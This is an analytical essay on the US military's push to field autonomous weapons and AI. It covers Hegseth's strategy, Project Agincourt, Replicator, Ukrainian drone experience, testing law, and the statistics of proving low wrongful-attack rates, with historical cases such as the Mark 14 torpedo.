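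Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how closely a system pursues the goals its designers intended. If he meant that, he was accepting software that sometimes does the wrong thing. The word can also mean agreement between departments, which would make his sentence a much milder complaint about bureaucracy. The first meaning seems more likely in a passage about AI, but the wording is ambiguous. The strategy also covers far more than weapons, including chatbots for the Pentagon's three million staff, so it is not simply an order to field untested weapons.

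Another passage is similarly ambiguous. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers" to several things, including data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation. Read literally, this means he wanted to remove obstacles to testing. But his list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing as one of the obstacles.

His orders on measurement and money are clearer. The Pentagon's AI office must report each month on how quickly seven lead projects deploy their technology, and must rank many others by speed and impact. A new board can waive requirements that are not in statute. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed. If a manager delays a lead project by six weeks to investigate a fault, the monthly report will show the delay but not any accident it prevented. The strategy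 also calls for measures of "mission impact", which could restore some balance if they include failures.

Trump's June memorandum is more even-handed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that it revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions. But the memorandum also requires national security AI to be reliable and controllable, calls for a test range, and orders an update of the directive on autonomous weapons. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, but it does not make adoption wait for those methods, since it tells agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay".

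Some of this haste may be a reasonable correction. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has emphasised that the Pentagon used too little AI in the past (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). If he is right, moving faster would at first bring it closer to a sensible level of reliance on AI.

### Project Agincourt

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. It would be the country's 12th combatant command, as Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Combatant commands direct forces from several services, and a four-star general or admiral would lead this one. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning it could control budgets and buy equipment somewhat as the Army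 or Navy does.

A one-year effort called Project Agincourt will do the preparatory work. Its leaders are Owen West, former director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Hegseth named it after the 1415 battle in which, he said, an outnumbered English army beat the French with "a new technology", the longbow. The battle is an odd precedent for fielding weapons early, because English archers had already used the longbow to win at Crécy in 1346.

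West and Strasiser issued their timetable on 30 November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services how to set up careers in robotics
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's powers
- 7 January 2027: send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander
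- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin work

According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. But National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. If National Law Review is right, the command could open on time but without the powers that set it apart.

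Dates for fielding equipment create more direct pressure than these deadlines, none of which requires anyone to trust a weapon. A headquarters, for example, can open on schedule without unproven drones. In a memorandum, Hegseth ordered the Army to put unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026 (Department of Defense, 2025). On 1 October 2026, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, autonomous fires (artillery and missiles) and systems for breaching obstacles by fiscal year 2028. Testing comes near the end of such a schedule, so when design or production runs late and the date stays fixed, less time is left for testing.

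The Pentagon has also made one office responsible for both speeding up the fielding of uncrewed systems and stopping it when necessary. Hegseth's memorandum of 29 June put a single manager in charge of most of the Pentagon's smaller drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots and autonomy software. The manager's office directs purchases, sets safety standards, decides when a system is ready for mass production and oversees operational testing. National Law Review reports that it also leads Project Agincourt. One advantage is that the manager can halt the fielding of any system without first having to persuade a rival department. But the manager would also be judging the office's own work, and must send the deputy secretary monthly progress updates under a memorandum that calls speed "paramount".

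### What Congress has offered

The administration has requested about $1.45 trillion for defence in 2027, including $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. According to MeriTalk, the reconciliation request includes $102.5 billion for new technologies and autonomous systems, of which $53.6 billion would expand drone production and $46 billion would pay for government-owned AI infrastructure.

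The Senate Appropriations Committee's regular spending bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, less than an eighth of what the administration wants for drone production alone. That total includes $3 billion more for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones, and $2 billion for a task force that counters enemy drones. But the committee's and the administration's figures don't cover the same things, and Congress could still pass a reconciliation bill in addition to the regular one.

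House appropriators called the administration's funding plan "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that purchases the Pentagon makes every year belong in the annual budget. Their concern was budgeting, but annual funding would also help prevent the military from trusting these weapons too early. Unlike a large one-off sum, it gives Congress a chance to see how last year's drones performed before it pays for more.

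Congress may not do much to slow the command itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill would authorise a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. According to National Law Review, only the Senate version contains this provision, so it may not become law.

### Can exercises and combat replace independent tests?

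In a letter of 19 October, West and Strasiser promised that results in competitions, exercises and combat would determine which weapons the Pentagon buys in quantity, and that it would cut the rest, according to MeriTalk. They also promised not to declare systems ready "on paper". The letter doesn't give a date for operational testing to begin.

Testing drones in military exercises is a serious safeguard, and better than relying on the manufacturer's claims. Exercises expose drones to jamming, bad weather and tired soldiers, which a laboratory can't easily reproduce. Engineers who watch a drone fail may be able to fix it within days. The promise to drop weapons that fail also counters the pressure to keep funding them because money has already been spent, though the first real test of that promise will come when a popular weapon with powerful supporters does badly.

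Competitions tend to overstate how well the winner performs. Suppose ten companies enter equally good drones that each hit the target half the time, and each drone gets ten attempts. There is about an 85% chance that at least one drone will score seven or more hits by luck. An army that buys that drone will believe it hits at least 70% of the time, when its true rate is 50%. The army can correct this by testing the winner again and ignoring its earlier score, but officials in a hurry may see no reason to.

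Exercises also leave out much of what makes autonomous targeting dangerous. A training range has few ambulances, refugees or farmers on tractors unless someone puts them there, so a drone could win competitions by destroying anything that looks roughly like a vehicle.

Combat involves the people and vehicles that tests lack, but its results are much harder to score. After a strike, nobody may know whether a burned-out truck was military or how many launches missed. The best-known success rates for terminal guidance in Ukraine still come from interviews. The US Army became too confident in Patriot because of its combat record in 1991.

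Fast field trials can replace some laboratory work, but they still need independent evaluators, whose budgets and careers don't depend on adoption. These evaluators choose some of the test conditions, count every launch and report failures to those deciding what to buy. The Pentagon has an office for this work, though Hegseth cut its staff in 2025. Independent evaluation doesn't have to slow everything down, because evaluators can attend the same exercises as the engineers and record the same flights. If a drone does well, they can test it again with civilian vehicles on the range before anyone lets it choose its own targets. Until then, troops could still use it with an operator approving each attack, as Altius crews reportedly do.

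## What makes armed forces slow to adopt them?

In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had apparently delivered only hundreds. Shortfalls like this support the view that armed forces are more likely to neglect useful machines than to trust bad ones. Many of the obstacles have more to do with budgets and careers than with what soldiers think of the software. A new weapon may need money that Congress has already assigned to ships, or threaten the careers of the officers who would have to approve it.

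### What a new weapon disrupts

Horowitz, who co-wrote the experiments on automation bias, argues that a military innovation spreads slowly if it demands a lot of money or a lot of organisational change. He calls this *adoption-capacity theory* and applies it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The money needed depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian companies already make the underlying technology. The organisational change is greatest when an innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main job, or lowers the status of the force's leaders.

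His best example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but had the world's best battleships, so it used carriers mainly to launch aircraft that spotted targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack by itself.

A swarm of small drones costs little, because each drone is cheap and much of the technology is commercial. But adopting one could require a lot of organisational change. An air force built around a few highly capable aircraft would have to accept large numbers of disposable ones, and promote people who understand both combat and software. The theory therefore predicts that swarms will appeal most to forces with little existing organisation to protect. Ukraine's rapid adoption of drones fits this prediction, but Ukraine was also fighting for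 its survival, so it is a poor test of the theory.

An uncrewed fighter is expensive and has no civilian market, so few countries can afford one. How much it disrupts an air force depends on what happens to its pilots' jobs. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Pilots would keep an important job flying alongside the Air Force's newer Collaborative Combat Aircraft, so if the theory is right, the Air Force should accept these aircraft more easily.

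The theory's weak point is measurement. In an exchange on the academic forum H-Diplo, critics objected that Horowitz had used terrorist groups' age to measure their flexibility, and argued that size was a better guide. Horowitz warns that explanations based on culture can become circular, since it is hard to know whether a force can adopt something until it has tried. When an air force turns down a drone, outsiders also find it hard to tell whether it is protecting its pilots' interests or sensibly rejecting an unreliable aircraft.

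### Pilots, infantry and promotion

Horowitz wrote in 2018 that the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, had been relatively hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft. If none of the jobs that lead to senior command involves drones, an ambitious officer has a good reason to avoid a drone unit, even if she thinks it is the future of her service. The Pentagon has only recently tried to change this, with Project Agincourt's order for new careers in robotics. Ryan writes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that the planned command would have its own career paths for officers and enlisted personnel.

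The US Army may be backing away from drones. In April and May 2026, about 3,500 American soldiers took part in an exercise in Germany against a force that included Ukrainian drone operators, who excelled, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*. The Army then decided to phase out a specialised drone unit less than a year old. Several leaders who had championed drones were gone by then, and the new acting chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve, wanted a return to the "fundamentals of Soldiering". Jalopnik's *Army Chief Chosen By Pete Hegseth Cancels Experimental Drone Battalion* identifies the unit as an airborne infantry battalion that had been designing and building its own small drones.

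The closure looks like an infantry service protecting its identity, but Hegseth wants unmanned systems in every division, so a general could also reasonably want every battalion to use drones instead of leaving them to one. Better evidence than the closure would be whether the battalion's experts end up teaching other units or go back to ordinary infantry work.

### Budgets written years ahead

The Pentagon plans its spending several years ahead, but jamming can change within months. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully designed anti-jamming device was obsolete within three months. At that pace, if a drone reached the front two years after officials settled on its design, jamming would have changed eight times.

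Congress also causes delays. If it doesn't pass a budget on time, it usually extends the previous year's spending through a continuing resolution, which generally prevents the Pentagon from starting new programmes. The military spent all of fiscal year 2025 under one, for the first time in its history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Large one-off sums haven't solved the problem. The committee found that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the government had committed only half the money from it. The committee has an interest here because it controls annual budgets but not reconciliation bills, though the spending rate still supports its view.

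The US Navy has had several of these problems at once. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), for which auditors interviewed more than 200 officials, found that uncrewed systems had to compete for money with ships, submarines and aircraft carriers, which left little for them. The Navy also fixed the requirements for its largest uncrewed boat and submarine projects at the start, before it could learn from prototypes. In 2021 its leaders published a plan to work differently, but they kept changing jobs, and by March 2025 the Navy had not carried out the plan. It has since put its robotic systems under a single purchasing office.

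With fixed requirements, testers at least know what the weapon is supposed to do. A drone whose software changes every month can adapt to new jamming, but last month's test results may no longer apply to it.

### Who gets the blame?

If an autonomous weapon kills friendly soldiers, investigators will ask who switched it on, but probably nobody will ask why it wasn't used when soldiers die without it. A commander who thinks only of her career may therefore leave a good weapon unused. Her choice looks like the algorithm aversion that experimenters try to measure, even though she might believe the machine is better than her own crew.

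It is hard to show how often fear of blame slows the adoption of autonomous weapons. The fear has some basis, since after Lieutenant White's death in 2003 an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer directing the battle. The more direct evidence concerns lost equipment. Small Wars Journal suggests that commanders may be reluctant to train with anything whose loss could lead to an extensive investigation, such as the Black Hornet, a ten-inch surveillance helicopter that sells for almost $200,000 per system. This is plausible but unproven. If it is true, an army could train more with its drones just by treating the cheap ones as expendable, like ammunition.

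### The Replicator programme

With Replicator, the Pentagon tried to overcome most of these obstacles at once. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced it in August 2023 as a way to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. She wanted systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was to deliver "multiple thousands" of them by August 2025.

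The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former official who said that only hundreds had reached the field by then. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase, said at the Brookings Institution that his team had supplied "hundreds of drones" and that thousands more were on contract (DefenseScoop, *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, 2025). He is probably the former official cited by the Congressional Research Service, so the two reports may not be independent. Allen left a few months before the deadline, and some of the drones on contract could have arrived in those months.

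Whether Replicator failed depends on what it was for. Allen called it "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Its supporters also say that it changed how the Pentagon buys technology. They may be right, and a few hundred drones in two years could still be fast by the Pentagon's standards. But the promise was to put thousands in the hands of troops, and drones that have been ordered but not delivered don't fulfil it.

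Some of the causes were predictable. In October 2023 the analyst Bill Greenwalt told a House committee that the Pentagon's buying system couldn't meet Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances, outside the normal rules. Replicator began without its own funding, so the Pentagon asked to move $300 million from elsewhere in its 2023 budget. According to written testimony published by the House Armed Services Committee, the programme would need several rounds of prototypes, and its senior advocates would have left by then. Hicks left with the Biden administration, Allen left in the summer of 2025, and the director of the Defense Innovation Unit resigned around the time of the deadline.

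Other causes were technical. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* cites unreliable hardware and supply bottlenecks. The article should be read with some caution, because it also gives Replicator's goal as hundreds of thousands of attack drones by 2028, which was not the goal Hicks announced. Responsible Statecraft, which is critical of Pentagon spending, also reports serious technical problems. Software for swarms was another problem. The Pentagon hired seven companies to work on autonomy and control, but the Congressional Research Service thought drones able to coordinate a mission by themselves would probably need further advances in AI or communications.

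Replicator is therefore much better evidence that the Pentagon buys slowly than that its soldiers distrust autonomy, because few of them had the chance to find out whether they trusted these systems. The programme has since moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which was then under Special Operations Command, according to The Washington Times (2025).

### What Ukrainian units stopped using

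Ukrainian units have the opposite problem. They get many drones and quickly find out which ones don't work. The Californian company Skydio sent them hundreds of its most capable drones, but Russian jamming drove them off course and they were lost, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US worried its drones failed to turn tide in Ukraine* (2024). Skydio then set out to build a new fleet. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, admitted that American drones of every class had a reputation in Ukraine for performing worse than others, the Kyiv Independent reported.

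Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius armed drones in 2024 because jamming often cut their communications and they missed their targets, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril replied that its drones had struck a significant number of Russian targets. Both accounts could be true, since a drone can hit many targets and still fail too often to be worth using. The Pentagon chose a version of the Altius for its Replicator program.

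The American-supplied Hornet has done well, and the Council on Foreign Relations presents it as a useful complement to Ukraine's own drones, so the country of origin wasn't the real problem. Ukrainian drones fail too. Small Wars Journal cites an estimate that nearly 20% of the country's FPV drones never took off because of technical or mechanical faults. But a unit can easily replace a $500 drone, and a nearby manufacturer can change the next batch.

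These rejections are good evidence that combat can correct excessive trust. According to Espreso, a Ukrainian news outlet relaying a report by Defense One, combat revealed flaws in American equipment that years of peacetime tests had missed. The rejections are weaker evidence against autonomy, because a drone that gets lost when its signals fail depends too much on those signals, and better onboard software is one remedy. Ukraine also uses a simpler remedy, guiding the drone through a fibre-optic cable that jammers can't affect.

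### Mistakes that combat doesn't correct

A pilot whose screen goes black knows at once that something has failed. A unit also soon notices if a drone fails on half its flights, because the chance of ten successes in a row is about one in 1,000.

Rare mistakes are much harder to notice. If a drone's software picked a civilian vehicle instead of a military one in one strike out of 500, a unit that made 100 strikes would have about an 82% chance of never seeing the mistake. An army that made 100,000 strikes with the same software would hit about 200 civilian vehicles.

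The unit may not recognise the mistake when it happens. A loitering munition destroys its camera when it explodes, and nobody is watching the video if the radio link has already failed or, as with Russia's late-model V2Us, never existed. The crew then knows only that the drone didn't come back, which is also true after a successful strike. People on the ground may know that it hit a bus, but if they are behind enemy lines, their account may never reach the crew. A force that doesn't much care about civilian deaths also has little reason to change the software when it learns of them.

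Armies at peace get almost none of this feedback. Ryan, a retired Australian general, writes that Western forces have often failed to modernise as fast as Ukraine and Russia. Ukrainian officers can tell them which radio frequencies the Russians jam, but that information goes out of date, and a war in the Pacific would involve longer distances and different weather. Large exercises against experienced opponents are probably the best substitute, because soldiers can learn how badly prepared they are without anyone being killed, as the American soldiers in Germany did.

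### The cost of waiting

The best-documented consequence of delay is a shortage of equipment when a war begins. Daniel Driscoll, then Army secretary, told Fox News that the Army started buying 13,000 Merops interceptors, which stop enemy drones, on the fifth day of its 2026 operation against Iran. He cited this as an example of speed, and it was fast, but it also means the Army had not ordered the interceptors before the fighting started. Drones had by then been killing soldiers in Ukraine for four years.

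"We were caught flat-footed," said Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He said the United States made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now had a stockpile of about 500,000, while Ukraine expected to build eight to ten million this year. Comparing the previous administration's production with the current stockpile flatters his own administration, but both figures are far below Ukraine's.

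The number of soldiers who died because of such delays is much less certain. When a drone kills a soldier, the defence has failed, but production figures can't establish that slow adoption was to blame. That depends on whether a suitable interceptor existed, whether the army could have bought it in time, and whether a crew would have known how to use it.

Advocates also argue that an army without precise autonomous weapons will use less precise ones, such as artillery, and kill more civilians. This is plausible, because a drone that hits one truck spares the houses that a barrage might destroy. But terminal guidance can provide much of that precision while a person still chooses the target. An army might also use the drones in addition to its artillery, which could raise the total harm. Testing the argument would require data on civilian deaths per military target destroyed, for both kinds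 of weapon in similar places. The usual case for faster adoption doesn't include those figures.

Precision doesn't help when the target is wrong. In February 2026 the United States mistook a girls' school in Iran for a military target and killed more than 100 people in a strike on it. Planners had used an AI targeting system, but the government hasn't released its findings, so it is unclear whether the software, the people or old information caused the mistake.

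The strongest argument against waiting is the warning by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that some changes can't be hurried once a major war has begun. Making drones in huge numbers would require alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives don't yet exist. Using the drones well would require new doctrine, training and supply chains. This is a good reason to build factories and train crews early, which an army can do without letting any drone choose its own targets.

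### Late, then in a hurry

An army can be slow to buy autonomous weapons and then rely on them too hastily. The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for 2027, up from an earlier budget of $225 million, according to The Cipher Brief. Deliveries have also sped up. In 2026 the Pentagon sent Central Command more than 1,300 attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026).

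People and training may not keep up with the technology. Less than 2% of the money for autonomous warfare goes to doctrine, training and integration, according to an opinion piece in The Hill summarised in Liberal.gr's *The Pentagon May Make a $55 Billion Mistake*. But 2% of $54.6 billion is still about $1.1 billion, and the services have their own training budgets, so the percentage is less damning than it sounds. The article does give a good historical example. When the United States bought large numbers of Predator drones for Iraq and Afghanistan, each continuous surveillance mission needed hundreds of specialists, and the training and doctrine took years to develop. David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in both wars, similarly argues in The National's *Ex-CIA chief David Petraeus warns US has technology but no strategy* (2026) that the country still lacks a concept of warfare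 to suit its new technology.

Suppose a brigade had received 20 drones in 2023. By now its crews would have crashed some of them, learned which vehicles the software confuses and trained their successors. If the brigade instead gets 500 drones two months before it deploys, its crews will know little beyond what the manufacturer has told them, and it will have too few pilots. Its commander can leave most of the drones unused or let the software do the missing pilots' work, and she will find the first option very hard once the fighting starts.

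## How much can testing prove before a weapon is fielded?

A crew that receives a new drone two months before a war has to rely on tests that other people ran. A few dozen trials can show that a weapon fails often, but it takes thousands to show that it almost never attacks the wrong target, and nobody is likely to pay for that many trials of a cheap drone. American law requires independent testing before the Pentagon buys a major weapon in quantity, but most small drones fall outside that rule. The office that oversees the testing lost most of its staff in 2025.

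### From the test range to the factory

A major American weapon normally goes through developmental testing and then operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the weapon meets its specification, such as whether its camera recognises a truck at the required distance. They expect to find faults and fix them. In operational testing, ordinary military users try the weapon under realistic combat conditions. According to the National Academies, this may be the only time anyone examines the whole system in a realistic setting before it enters service.

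While a weapon is being tested, the factory builds it in small numbers, a stage called low-rate initial production. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major programme can't go beyond this stage until it completes its initial operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads an independent office in the Pentagon, must approve the test plans in writing beforehand. Afterwards, the director reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

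Several provisions are meant to keep the tests trustworthy. The contractor's employees can't help run them, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. Computer modelling and simulation don't count as operational testing by themselves. The director, not the programme's managers, decides how many weapons to buy for the tests. But the money comes from the programme's budget, so its managers have a reason to want fewer trials.

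The law doesn't require a weapon to pass its tests. The Pentagon can start full production after a bad report, as long as the tests are finished and Congress has received the report. The law also restricts production rather than use, so a force could lawfully fight with a few hundred early-production drones that nobody had finished testing. If officials send a weapon into combat early, the director must report on it "as soon as practicable". Early use may be sensible in an emergency, when an imperfect weapon can be better than none.

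### Which drones fall outside the strictest rules?

Section 4171 applies to "major" programmes. A programme generally counts as major if the Pentagon expects to spend more than $1 billion developing it or more than $4.5 billion buying it, in 2024 prices, according to *Title 10, Armed Forces*, PolicyRisk's summary of the law. A Hornet drone costs $6,000, so the Pentagon could buy almost 750,000 of them before reaching the second figure. The defense secretary may choose to designate a smaller programme as major.

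An uncrewed fighter could easily cost enough to fall under the rule, but FedLexGraph's *Chapter 321* shows that the law exempts any programme that uses the Pentagon's rapid prototyping or rapid fielding routes. The law also exempts certain purchases of software and associated hardware, so a drone's targeting software could be exempt even if the drone was not.

An exempt drone may still get thorough tests. Each service has its own test agency, and a Pentagon instruction of December 2024 also covers systems bought through "non-standard acquisition plans", according to *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the testing office (DOT&E). A companion document, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), sets out procedures for the operational testing of autonomous systems. Some autonomous weapons also need senior review. But the Pentagon can change these policies without the act of Congress needed to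 change section 4171.

The main rapid route, the middle tier of acquisition, is meant to deliver a weapon within five years. By February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's staff told auditors that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. The auditors didn't identify a service that had done so.

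Rapid programmes don't always deliver quickly. GAO looked closely at eight that were under way in 2026 and found that seven relied on immature technology, MeriTalk reported. Some earlier rapid programmes ended with nothing the military could field. But the usual route is too slow for small drones. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a weapon, and by then a drone designed to resist today's jamming would be useless.

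GAO thinks better testing could speed up fielding. In an earlier review, it compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early and test repeatedly as the design changes, but the Pentagon's policies for major and middle-tier programmes mostly didn't require this, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

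### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers fly a drone 300 times over a mix of military and civilian vehicles, and it never attacks the wrong one. The drone could still make a mistake in one attack out of 100.

Let *p* be the drone's true rate of wrongful attacks. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

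- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*

This value is called the 95% upper bound. A drone with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all the trials. The last column of the table shows the average number of wrongful attacks to expect if the true error rate equals the bound.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Wrongful attacks in 5,000 uses |
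|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 500 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |

The bound limits how high the error rate is likely to be, but it doesn't predict the rate. A perfect drone would also pass 300 trials, so an army that used this one 5,000 times might commit no wrongful attacks or about 50, and it couldn't tell from the trials which to expect. One mistake during the tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and testers would then need roughly 470 trials with only that one mistake to show a rate below 1%.

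Independent trials are hard to achieve on a test range. If testers park the same trucks in the same 30 arrangements and fly past each arrangement ten times, they will record 300 trials. But if the drone produces the same result on all ten passes, as it may, they have learned only about as much as they would from 30 trials, and the bound is 10%. The sample also shrinks when testers want results for particular conditions. If they spread 300 flights evenly over ten settings, such as snow, dusk and a crowded harbour, each setting gets only 30.

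Firing 30,000 drones at $6,000 each would cost $180 million, but testers can avoid much of that cost by reusing drones fitted with dummy warheads. Each drone would record what it would have attacked and then fly home. At 100 flights a day, 30,000 flights would take 300 days, which is feasible for a weapon that an army will use for ten years, but not if its software changes every month.

How much proof an army needs depends partly on what it would do without the drone. If human pilots attack the wrong vehicle 2% of the time under the same conditions, 300 trials without that mistake are good evidence that the drone makes it less often, and insisting on 30,000 would delay a safer weapon.

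Besides test flights, engineers can draw on their understanding of why a weapon works, which often lets them predict how it will behave in situations they haven't tried. They don't need to fire a missile 3,000 times to learn whether its fuel will burn, for example. Aegis and Patriot run software that follows fixed rules, so engineers can at least read the rules and look for cases in which they would go wrong. Engineers can still miss some of those cases, as Patriot's record in 2003 shows.

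### When the software has learned from examples

Engineers can't read the rules in software trained on examples, so they have to rely much more on trials. They also learn less from those trials than the formula suggests, because 3/*n* holds only if the drone meets the same mix of conditions in war as in testing.

Testing probably can't prove that a weapon will work in conditions it wasn't tested in. Suppose a drone learned to recognise tanks from pictures taken in summer, and passed 3,000 trials on a dry range. In January the tanks are white, half buried in snow and covered with netting. The drone's error rate could now be 0.1% or 20%, and we couldn't tell which from the earlier trials. Engineers usually measure progress with figures such as the share of pictures the software labels correctly, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of this kind may not correlate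 directly with performance in operations.

An enemy will also look for the drone's weaknesses. Suppose the software fails in only 1% of situations, all of them involving a tarpaulin draped over a vehicle at a certain angle. The drone would succeed in about 99% of random trials. But once enemy soldiers discover the weakness, they can drape all their trucks that way, and the drone will fail nearly every time. Testers can partly prepare for this by having a "red team" try to fool the weapon. However, the number of tricks the team finds depends on its skill and time, so nobody can use that number to calculate the highest failure rate an enemy could cause.

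Test results may not hold after a software update. When engineers retrain the software to recognise snow-covered tanks, the new version may do worse on tractors, which the old one handled well. The 3,000 clean trials tested only the old version. Testers can repeat a selection of them to check for new faults, but to get the same bound they have to run another 3,000. With monthly updates, that means about 100 flights a day for as long as the drone stays in service. An army could update less often, but then its drones would fall behind changes in the enemy's jamming. It could also update the radio without changing the targeting software, provided that the two are independent.

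### What simulation can add

Simulation is very good at finding faults, since a computer can fly a virtual drone millions of times at almost no cost. Engineers can put ambulances, refugees and friendly tanks in every scene without endangering anyone, and can rerun every old scenario overnight after an update. They can also learn which situations the software handles worst and use their expensive live flights to test those.

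But a million simulated flights without an error give a bound on the error rate only in the simulated world. If the programmers didn't include tarpaulins, the simulation can't show whether the drone would misidentify one. A simulator also wouldn't have reproduced the interference that apparently led to Lieutenant White's death in 2003 unless somebody had already known about it. DOT&E, the testing office, accepts that digital models are useful but says testers must combine them with live data to reflect "operational realities".

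A sensible check is to run the same 200 scenarios on the range and in the simulator and compare the results. If the virtual drone makes the same mistakes as the real one, engineers have some reason to trust the simulator in similar scenarios. But if only the real drone confuses tractors with tanks, engineers can learn very little about how it will behave around tractors, even from a million virtual flights.

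An army can also gather evidence after it fields the drone. The software can mark the target it would attack while an operator makes the decision, and engineers can later compare their choices. If the software marked no wrong targets in 3,000 missions, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.1% for that version in that theatre. Project Agincourt's exercises and combat trials could produce such a record. Operators make mistakes too, so somebody would have to check the video, especially when the operator and the software agreed. Still, this is probably the best alternative to waiting years for proof or trusting software that nobody has tested enough.

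### A torpedo and a gun

Small tests can't prove that a fault is rare, but they are excellent at catching common faults. The US Navy learned this painfully from the Mark 14, the main torpedo its submarines carried at the start of the Second World War.

Torpedoes cost about $10,000 each in the 1930s, and the Navy was reluctant to destroy them in tests. It had tried the torpedo's new magnetic exploder, designed to go off beneath a ship's keel, in only two live shots at an old submarine in 1926, and one failed. The Navy did not test the production version live before the war.

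After Pearl Harbor, submarine captains reported torpedoes that passed harmlessly under ships, exploded too soon, or hit the hull and didn't explode. The Bureau of Ordnance, which had developed the torpedo, at first blamed the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire several torpedoes through a fishing net in Australia, and the holes showed that they ran about 11 feet too deep. Once crews corrected for depth, it became more obvious that the magnetic exploder was going off too soon. After the Navy switched it off in 1943, crews found that the backup contact exploder often failed when a torpedo hit a ship squarely. In one test that summer, seven out of ten exploders dropped onto a steel plate did not go off.

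If 70% of square hits failed, three such hits in testing before the war would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem. Instead, the Navy needed almost two years of fighting to correct all three faults. Each fault had made the next harder to see, which is another reason to retest a weapon after fixing it. The Mark 14 was not an autonomous weapon, but it is a clear example of institutional over-trust, because the Bureau trusted its own design over the reports of the people using it.

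Testing exposed problems with the Sergeant York gun, but the Army had started buying it before operational testing was complete. It was an armoured anti-aircraft gun whose radar and computer found aircraft, ranked them and aimed the barrels. Press accounts of a 1982 demonstration describe the turret swinging towards the stand where officers were watching, though it didn't fire. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun in August 1985 after further poor results in realistic trials. By then the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion and received dozens of guns.

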